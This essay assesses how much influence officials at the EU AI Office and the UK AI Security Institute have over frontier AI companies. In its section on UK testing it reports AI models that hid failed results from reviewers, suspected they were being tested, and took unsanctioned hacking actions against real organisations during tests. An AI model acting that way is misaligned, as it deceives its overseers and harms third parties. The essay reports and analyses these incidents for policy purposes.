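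A formal case would face a serious legal difficulty because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

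This dispute matters more for the Brussels effect than the size of any fine. If the exemption covers the incidents, the EU has the least control during development, when a model may first do something dangerous, and a company could avoid most of the rules by using its strongest model only internally. If the Commission's broader reading prevails, the Act will govern how OpenAI and Anthropic run tests in California. They are unlikely to build a second, safer test environment just for models they plan to sell in Europe, so the change would apply to everything they test.

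### Are there enough people to use the powers?

In July, a Commission official told Soares that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked in the Safety Unit and another 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. Soares names eight large companies in connection with the Code. If the Safety Unit only supervised those eight companies, it would have fewer than five people for each.

The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office. McNeil reported this as an expansion already under way, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which expects the current team to act mostly on complaints. The number 160 is hard to assess without knowing what each person would do. If transformative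 AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect, a team that reaches full size in 2030 might be too late.

Recruitment has been difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI that year. It also compared AISI's initial £100 million in funding with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The office can get expertise from the Scientific Panel and from specialist AI safety firms. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Outsiders can run tests for the office, but it still needs officials who can tell whether a company's answer is evasive.

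People who follow the office disagree about what it should focus on. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that it must not spend its resources solely on hacking and loss of control, because fundamental rights matter too. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in August that he hoped the office would not waste its energy on "niche concerns". By October, after a series of AI hacking incidents, he was complaining that enforcement of the Act was not at the level he wanted, according to Uuk's newsletter that month.

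Because numbers are small, each competent recruit is more valuable, other things being equal, though how much any one of them can decide is a separate matter. The timing is bad for newcomers, however, because Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules are enforced for years. That period ends in early February 2027, probably before most recruits to the 2027 posts start.

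### Can a bloc without leading AI companies control them?

Sceptics think the EU has too little influence over frontier AI for its rules to matter much. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third in AI, behind the United States and China. Mistral is the only European company among the Code's best-known signatories. The most capable models come from American companies, which make the important decisions about training before any European official sees a product. The US government also has powers that the EU lacks. Bertuzzi mentions that a model based on Anthropic's Mythos was withdrawn under American export controls because of its hacking ability, while the EU was still waiting for its first enforcement powers.

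Europe also depends on the companies it regulates, and a company that expects the Commission to back down has less reason to comply. If the Commission ordered a leading model off the market, European businesses would lose it too, and the American government might retaliate. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a competition law in July 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might react the same way to enforcement of the AI Act.

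The usual reply is that the EU can regulate companies based elsewhere because it controls the terms of sale in a market of 450 million people. A developer that left would lose its European customers to competitors. The EU also bases its fines on worldwide turnover, so a company can't reduce them by earning little in Europe. EU rules changed how American technology companies handle personal data, even though the EU had no equivalent of Google.

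Both sides are partly right, because the EU can expect to win many modest improvements but to lose if it tries to stop a company from building something. As in the earlier example, a company will accept a worldwide change as long as it costs less than making a separate European version and less than losing the European market. Giving outside evaluators another two weeks or guarding a model more carefully probably meets both conditions. Cancelling a training run probably doesn't, if the company believes that the winner of the AI race will earn trillions. The comparison with data protection is also limited, because privacy rules apply to data about Europeans, while the greatest risks from AI may arise inside an American laboratory before a model has any European customers.

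On the evidence so far, EU rules have changed what companies must document and report to a regulator, and may have changed a few company policies. Nobody has shown that the rules changed a decision to train or release a frontier model outside Europe. The AI Office's powers are only four months old, so this is only weak evidence against their influence, but a candidate who joins the office for its worldwide influence is relying on what it will do in the future.

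### What would show a real change

A company can answer every question from EU regulators without changing its behaviour. The most convincing evidence of a change would be a dated record of a decision. Suppose a company planned to release a model in March, the AI Office questioned one of its tests in February, and the company's internal messages show that it then delayed the release worldwide to fix the problem. The Commission could demand such records under Article 91, but the public might never see them.

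Outsiders would have to rely on comparisons, and the most useful involve duties that exist only in Europe, because a company that improves its incident reporting in 2026 may be responding to California. Manipulation is a good candidate, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. If companies that had never tested for manipulation began doing so after signing the Code, and then changed models sold worldwide because of the results, that would be strong evidence of EU influence. Comparing signatories with Meta would help less, because Meta has the same legal duties.

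The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they have changed since the hacking incidents, and their answers could also provide evidence. But both companies had good reasons of their own to isolate their tests better after such an embarrassment, so the EU could take credit only for improvements they would not have made anyway.

Officials also need a way to check the answers. The Future Society and two other nonprofits, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk's November newsletter. The Commission could start by using Article 92 to repeat a company's safety test. If it got a worse result and the company then fixed the model for users in every country, that would be much better evidence of a Brussels effect than another company signing the Code.

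## Does UK testing change what companies and governments do?

AISI has no legal power over AI companies, so its tests matter only if someone chooses to act on them. It grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Since then, leading companies have agreed to let AISI examine models before release. AISI reports its findings to the developer and ministers, and publishes some of them.

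### How the process can break down

UK testing starts when a company shares a model with AISI. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

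On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all, following talks with the Americans. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again within a month, but the episode showed that it needs consent from the White House as well as from the company.

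Once AISI has access to a model, its tests have to measure the right thing. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs in one AISI evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. AISI also caught Astra hiding failed results from reviewers.

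Testing can also do harm directly. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI said active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner and that it would look to introduce it, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. After this incident, a company could reasonably hesitate to lend AISI an unreleased model.

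AISI then reports to the developer, which may have little time to respond. AISI ran its cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A company can tighten a filter in a week, but it probably can't retrain a model. Ministers have more time, but they can't order the company to do anything.

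Publication puts some pressure on companies, because customers, journalists and other governments can read the results. But the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch. AISI also states in its research agenda that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, because the work is sensitive. When AISI publishes no warning about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems or kept them private.

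### The cyber tests of 2026

The cyber tests run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) have the best public documentation. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was a set of short challenges in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

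The second test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI's range, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also warned that ranges like this would soon be too easy for the best models, so results would no longer distinguish between them. This proved right the following month, when a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

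AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The range's defences also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

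| Model | Cyber range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

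GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, results went from three successes in ten on an easy range to twelve in twelve on a hard one within eight months, which is a very large change.

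The Zero Energy result drew a government response on the day AISI published it, when the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The Five Eyes alliance, which includes GCHQ, had already warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months, as Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. AISI gave the NCSC a striking new fact to support advice it would probably have given in some form anyway, and organisations can still ignore that advice.

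The test had less visible effect on OpenAI, which had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework when it launched the model. AISI's results supported that rating, which is useful to anyone who doubts a company's assessment of its own model, but they gave OpenAI no reason to change it.

The April test may have changed AISI's own plans more than anyone else's. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but it had announced the model before AISI published its results, and there is no public record of AISI causing the restriction. AISI and the NCSC also published *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, advice on how defenders can use AI, that month, but before the Mythos Preview results.

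### What companies have fixed

There is better evidence that AISI has influenced safeguards, the filters and training that stop a model from helping with something dangerous. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of these reports had led to engineering fixes and better filters. Anthropic said the same month that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the system in response instead of just blocking that method.

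These are the companies' own accounts, and cooperating with a government makes a company look responsible. But the accounts are specific and match the government's claims. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said that AISI works directly with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. It is less clear how many of these weaknesses would have remained without AISI. The companies' own testers, or the outside testers they hire, might have found the same weaknesses soon afterwards or missed them entirely.

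No public record shows that AISI has made a company cancel or delay a release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham had telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days earlier, and AISI published the Zero Energy results the day after, but nothing on the record links the delay to AISI or to the call. Anthropic also had its own security failures to worry about, including the three break-ins by its models during tests.

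### The letter to the Prime Minister

The clearest case of AISI influencing government came that same weekend. On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their concerns in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence suggests today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

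Their main worry was AI that builds its successors with little human involvement, which they said had "come a lot closer in recent months". As Faisal recounts, they cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. They also cited Anthropic's figure that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but concluded that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

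The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the House of Commons committees question the Prime Minister. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he read out the directors' conclusion and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He also asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon.

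*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's plans for a new Cabinet committee, which he would chair, to oversee the opportunities and risks of AI. He also announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the compact, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage the risks, and AI would serve the public good. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

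Much of this was already under way before the letter. Britain was due to take over the G20 presidency anyway. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promoted the same day, was already before Parliament, and the Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the date on the letter.

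Burnham had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Bank of England had also just warned about frontier models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, had already asked him in the Commons in September about Anthropic's decision to withhold its model from AISI.

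Burnham used the letter's words to explain the danger to MPs, and by publishing it he made AISI's warning part of the government's public case. The Cabinet committee and the compact are harder to attribute to the letter. Governments rarely produce either at short notice, so officials had probably been preparing them for some time, and the directors may have written the letter with the hearing in mind. But the Prime Minister's Office mentions his conversations with AISI "over recent days", so AISI staff may have shaped the plans before the directors wrote the letter. If so, AISI had more influence than the letter alone did.

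The test results may have mattered less than AISI's position in government. The directors used AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the figures about AI doing research came from the companies. A think tank could have compiled the same figures, but the Prime Minister would probably not have read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

So far the result is a set of promises. No other government has to sign the compact, and it does not yet bind any company. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.

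### Is voluntary testing enough?

In October 2026 the political news site PoliticsHome ran an article asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes it as "treading a delicate path". Companies may share less with AISI if it starts to act like a regulator, but if it stays close to them, MPs may doubt that it protects the public.

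In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether Britain needed a law. The letter was prompted partly by the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Critics of the voluntary model can point out that it depends on company goodwill. Its defenders can reply that companies benefit from cooperating, because they get expert testing from people who work closely with the intelligence services and can tell customers and governments that an independent body has examined their models. These are fairly durable reasons to keep cooperating, but they're weakest when a company suspects its new model is dangerous and is racing a competitor to release it. A test matters most then, but the company also has the most to lose from a bad result.

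AISI's findings are also not binding. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite giving it a "Critical" rating that AISI's tests supported. The launch may have been justified, since the public version has safeguards that AISI had switched off for its tests. But OpenAI made that judgement, and AISI could not have overruled it. AISI's job is to inform governments, which can pass laws if they dislike what they learn, so its value depends on governments being willing to act.

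Testing could make things worse by lending credibility to a release. A company can mention in its launch documents that a government institute tested the model, and a hurried reader may think the government approved it. AISI does not certify models and is frank about the limits of its reports, but far fewer people read the reports than hear about the launch. Ministers who can point to AISI may also feel less pressure to legislate. Nobody can show that this has happened, although Ritchie noted in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an August 2026 argument for binding rules, that the government still had not delivered the regulation Labour promised in 2024. Without AISI, though, companies would probably release most of the same models, and the public would have to rely more heavily on the companies' own tests.

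The last complaint is that too much happens in secret. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and companies would stop sharing weaknesses if AISI published them before they were fixed. But those reasons don't explain why AISI was slow to meet MPs. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee complained that it had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for confirmation, and then received a date when its members would be away. If even a parliamentary committee has trouble getting a meeting, voters have little chance of judging how well AISI uses its influence.

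Legal enforcement would solve some of these problems and create others. Despite its legal powers, the EU's AI Office had only asked questions by early December 2026, while AISI had tested several frontier models, some of them before release. Companies may also speak more frankly to a tester that can't punish them. Legal powers matter most when a company refuses access or considers a fix too burdensome, because AISI can only ask it to cooperate. Even a British law would not have easily settled the dispute over Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic would have had to choose between a demand from the British government and a request from the White House. The inspection powers the government proposed in October could give Britain some of the benefits of both approaches, provided companies keep sharing models early with a government that can penalise them.

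## How much of that influence does one official have?

When AISI warns a company about a weak safeguard, or the AI Office demands documents from one, dozens of people may have worked on the message. One official's share of the influence depends on how much her superiors let her decide, and on whether someone else in her job would have decided differently.

### Why ministers leave so much to officials

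80,000 Hours bases its case for British government jobs on the discretion officials have. Ministers have the final say, but they can't oversee everything a department does, and they spend much of their time representing the government in public. Officials have the most discretion when a minister wants a change but won't follow it closely, when a minister has a goal but no plan, or when small details have large effects. One official described a Treasury review of a department's spending in which ministers looked only at larger sums, so she was able to settle how to spend £250 million by persuading senior colleagues.

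Academic research supports the idea that individual officials can shape policy. *How Policy is Really Made* (Page, 2006) draws on interviews with about 120 British officials who had worked on regulations and about 150 in the middle grades. In one case, ministers who wanted to reform grants to local councils had told their officials little more than that the system should be fairer and easier to understand, two conflicting aims. The officials had to work out the rest and then ask for a "steer", an instruction that the minister might not hold them to. In another case, a manager told two people who had never done any policy work to write the regulations for a major agency.

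Details like these can make a law powerful or nearly useless. Page's example is the definition of a dangerous dog. An AI law has many similar definitions. If a British law allowed inspections only after a company "releases" a model, a company could avoid inspection of its strongest model by keeping it for internal use.

Page's interviews are about 20 years old, and none of the cases he describes is about AI. He also found that ministers took the least interest in uncontentious or very detailed subjects. Frontier AI is still a detailed subject, but it is now contentious, and the Prime Minister plans to chair a Cabinet committee on it. A British AI official today probably has less say over policy goals than Page's officials had, but she may have as much say over the definitions and a better chance of a minister reading her advice.

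### What an average leaves out

80,000 Hours divided the government's entire 2017–18 budget of £802 billion by the number of civil servants at different levels to show how much is at stake.

| Group | Number of people | Budget per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| All civil servants | 419,400 | £2 million |
| Graduate-scheme level and above | 145,320 | £6 million |
| Senior civil service | 5,100 | £157 million |

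Every row uses the same £802 billion. The first row divides it among all staff, including call handlers, while the last attributes all of it to senior officials. Much of the money goes on things like state pensions and debt interest, which no official can redirect alone.

Even a fairer average would be a poor measure of what one more person changes. Hiring one more civil servant that year would not have added £2 million to the government's budget, and the average would have fallen by about £5. Most officials probably have almost no counterfactual impact in most years, though the Treasury official's may have been millions of pounds.

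Budgets are an especially poor guide to an official's influence in AI safety, because AISI's influence comes from what it finds out about models that other people build. Dividing AISI's £66 million by its 100 or so technical staff gives about £660,000 each, a third of the figure for the average civil servant, but that doesn't mean an AISI researcher has a third of the influence.

The number of people who work on a decision is a better guide to one official's influence. 80,000 Hours counted about 80 people in the Government Office for Science, which looks at future technologies, and the Safety Unit has roughly half as many. In a team of that size, a new recruit may well be the only person who has read a company's safety report closely.

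### Does the unit matter more than the rank?

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, says that a job's unit matters more than its rank. It also says that in some of the few influential posts, one official has almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft law, or over tens or even hundreds of millions of euros a year.

They call impact in the Commission "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials in 95 out of 100 posts each do one unit of good and those in the other five each do 100. The average is about six units, but a recruit placed at random has a 95 per cent chance of doing one.

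*Conflict inside the European Commission is a key factor* (Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh, 2015) gives their view some independent support. It reconstructs how 48 legislative proposals took shape between 1999 and 2009, mainly from 150 interviews with the officials involved. Officials below the level of the commissioners often made far-reaching choices. But in more than three quarters of the cases, parts of the Commission disagreed substantially, typically three or four departments at a time, and the outcome depended on which departments took part and which were strongest. A junior official in the AI Office could therefore win an argument in her own unit and then lose it to another department. The study compared departments, so it can't show that an individual's unit matters more than her rank.

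Gabriele Mazzini's career is better evidence for that. He was the lead author of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. European Angel Summit's *Gabriele Mazzini*, a speaker biography, lists him as a team leader, which is below head of unit. He had joined the Commission in 2017 to work on law and new technology, two years before it decided to regulate AI, so he was already there and had the expertise when the subject became important.

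Even so, Mazzini did not write the part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI. He told Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the Parliament and the national governments later added the rules for general-purpose models to his proposal. The negotiators then had to decide "very quickly" how to identify the riskiest models. They chose the amount of computing power used in training, partly because President Biden's executive order on AI had just used the same measure. A few people thus determined which companies would have the heaviest duties, and an official with a better measure ready might have changed the law.

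Geoffrey Irving had a similar opportunity in London after he left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that in his first few days the government asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, in which leading AI companies promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Very few jobs offer a chance like that so early, though he doesn't say what he changed, and the companies could have rejected any wording they disliked.

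Irving's case supports the claim about being in the right place, but not the claim about rank, because he arrived as a director. The person who knows the subject tends to write the text, so rank probably matters less for drafting than for warnings. When AISI wrote to the Prime Minister in November, its two directors signed the letter.

### Who decided what companies must test?

The history of the Code of Practice only partly supports the Commission staff's claim that even junior officials have a say over which evaluations companies must run. Legislators had left the rules for general-purpose models vague, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), so the Code's drafters had a great deal to decide. But the drafters were thirteen experts appointed by the Commission, not Commission officials, and they received feedback from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech watered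 down AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission described the AI Office's role as helping to organise the drafting, coordinating the discussions and documenting the results.

Martin Ebers complained in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the experts' third draft of the Code made companies bring in external evaluators before releasing the riskiest models, which the AI Act does not require. He thought the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it. The final Code still required external evaluation in many cases. On this question, a handful of academics probably had more influence than anyone employed by the AI Office.

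Companies also had influence. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional. The third draft made it optional. The group also objected that model providers got their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants could do little more than submit questions and vote on them. The Commission told Kroet that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

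Officials had more direct control over the guidelines on which models the rules cover. Their working paper proposed 10²² calculations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By the final version in July 2025, they had changed their position on several points, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. A higher threshold would free some smaller developers from the law altogether.

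AI Office staff have had more to decide since enforcement began in August 2026, because they write the questions to companies and judge the answers. A technology specialist who adds a question about models that a company uses only internally might learn something no outsider knew, but her head of unit can delete the question.

### A worked example

The Treasury case allows a rough estimate of one official's impact. 80,000 Hours guesses, from what it calls rough impressions, that a talented civil servant could improve how well the government spends money by 1 to 10 per cent. Improving a £250 million decision by 1 per cent does as much good as spending another £2.5 million.

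The official can take credit only for what her replacement would not have achieved. Suppose the replacement would have had a 60 per cent chance of making the same improvement, and would otherwise have made none. Suppose also that an official gets one opportunity of this size every five years.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | £250 million | £250 million | The Treasury case |
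| Value of the improvement | £2.5 million (1%) | £25 million (10%) | 80,000 Hours' guess |
| After a 60% chance that the replacement would have done the same | £1 million | £10 million | The 60% is invented |
| Per year, with one such decision every five years | £200,000 | £2 million | The five years are invented |

80,000 Hours' own estimate of hundreds of thousands of pounds a year in an important field is near the lower end of this range. That is a lot of good for one person to do, but it is a small fraction of the £2 million or £157 million in the earlier table because it counts only an improvement to the spending, not the spending itself.

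The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the replacement were 90 per cent likely to make the same improvement, the annual range would fall to between £50,000 and £500,000. If the official also had only one such decision to make in a 20-year career, the range would fall by another three quarters.

### Why the sum is harder for AI safety

An estimate of the value of an AI safety decision can't start from a sum of money like the £250 million. For example, an AISI researcher might persuade her team to spend a month attacking one safeguard that a company uses to stop its model from helping to build a biological weapon. Her choice helps only if the team finds a flaw that the company would have missed, the company fixes it properly, and somebody would otherwise have used the flaw to cause a disaster.

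Every number in this estimate is invented. Suppose the chance of finding such a flaw is 5 per cent, the chance of a proper fix is 50 per cent, and the chance that the flaw would have led to a disaster is one in 1,000. The chance that the month's work prevents a disaster is then one in 40,000. If there is again a 60 per cent chance that the replacement would have chosen the same target, the researcher's own contribution is one in 100,000. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that is an average of ten lives saved by a month's work.

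But nobody knows the chance of finding the flaw or the chance of a disaster to within a factor of ten. The answer could be a tenth of a life if both estimates are ten times too high, or 1,000 lives if both are ten times too low. The Treasury estimate also varied, but it started from money that an auditor could trace. A disaster that doesn't happen leaves no such record, so the researcher could work for 20 years without learning which answer was closer.

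Supporters of these careers can reasonably argue that the high estimate is so large that even a small chance of it justifies the job. But this argument supports working on AI safety in general much more than it supports doing so in government, because the same numbers would apply to a researcher who looked for the same flaw at a company or a nonprofit.

### Would someone else have done the same?

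If the impact of a government job is "often entirely counterfactual", as the Commission staff claim, then the 60 per cent in the Treasury example should often be zero.

This may be nearly right in a development aid unit. One Brussels-based commenter on their post had heard of people with less than four years in the Commission deciding how to distribute millions of euros of aid. The commenter thought someone who simply asked for the evidence behind each project would make a massive difference.

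It is much less plausible at AISI. Irving writes that he had never before worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". An official's replacement there, as in the Safety Unit, would probably make many of the same decisions.

Competition from like-minded candidates can cancel out a large difference in influence. Suppose a good decision in the Safety Unit reduces AI risk five times as much as one in a national ministry, but whoever took the job instead would have made the same decision 90 per cent of the time in the Safety Unit and 50 per cent of the time in the ministry. The two jobs then have the same counterfactual impact, because 10 per cent of five equals 50 per cent of one. These numbers are invented as well, but they show why someone who cares about AI safety shouldn't dismiss a less obvious post where few colleagues share that concern.

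People who share a concern may still differ in how well they do the job, though. Two evaluators may both fear that people will lose control of AI, but only one may notice that a company's test is too easy to detect that risk. The size of the recruitment round also matters. Someone who takes one of the AI Office's 40 or so new posts displaces roughly the 41st-best candidate. The best candidate may be far stronger than that person, while the 39th-best is almost exactly as good. If the office can't find 40 suitable people, nobody is displaced.

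Many people in the field worry about AI, so someone who narrowly misses a post at AISI may well take a safety job at a nonprofit instead. The successful candidate has then changed little at AISI, but has indirectly given the nonprofit another employee.

The most senior officials are probably the hardest to replace. Irving used his essay to appeal for experienced research directors to take over his job, which suggests that AISI had no obvious successor. An outstanding candidate for such a post could make a large difference even though her colleagues share her aims.

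### What an official can't do

British civil servants can argue with a minister in private, but they have to carry out the minister's decision. Someone who took a government job to slow down AI development could therefore end up writing a plan to speed it up. 80,000 Hours also warns civil servants not to mislead ministers for the sake of a better outcome, because the system depends on ministers being able to trust their officials.

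EU officials face similar limits. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Mazzini told Spence that the Parliament and the national governments kept adding obligations to the law instead of refining it. He thought one addition, a ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, was too rigid. He left the Commission in July 2024, and his concerns about the Act led him to quit, according to the notes for SHIFT's podcast episode *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2025).

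Officials can't campaign in public either. Evas, a Commission legal officer who worked on the AI Act, published an article on the reasoning behind it, with the usual note that the views were her own. Officials may explain a law this way, but they can't tell a newspaper that their commissioner is ignoring a dangerous model. The AISI directors published their letter because the Prime Minister asked them to. Researchers at a nonprofit could have given the same warning on television without anyone's permission.

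An official may not stay with the subject, either. Page found that British officials spent about three years in a job on average, and only 31 per cent of those he interviewed had done similar work before. Someone who has just learned to judge an AI evaluation may have to move to pensions policy to get promoted. Specialists at AISI and in the Safety Unit are less likely to have to move, since their employers hired them for one subject.

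Finally, an official can be wrong. If the Treasury official had made the spending 5 per cent worse, she would have wasted the equivalent of £12.5 million. Errors in AI policy may be harder to notice. For example, the computing threshold in the AI Act could miss a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power, although the Commission can change the threshold or apply the stricter rules to a model below it.

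The risk is greatest for officials who expect to have the most counterfactual impact. If an official makes the same choice her replacement would have made, she does no extra harm if it turns out badly. But if she persuades a minister to do something nobody else in the department would have suggested, she is responsible for the whole difference it makes, so she has a particularly strong reason to let sceptical colleagues check her advice first.

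## How did changes in British and EU priorities after 2024 alter the case?

An official's influence depends on what ministers or commissioners want, and their priorities have changed since 2024 in both London and Brussels. The British government promised a law on the most powerful models, then put economic growth first, and became alarmed about AI again in autumn 2026. The EU dropped or postponed several of its AI rules but kept the ones for frontier models. These changes affected some jobs far more than others.

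### Britain puts growth first

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech later that month, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, the new government repeated the aim but named no AI bill. It was still a very good time for a lawyer or policy official who cared about AI safety to join the government, because somebody would have to decide which companies the law covered and what it required of them.

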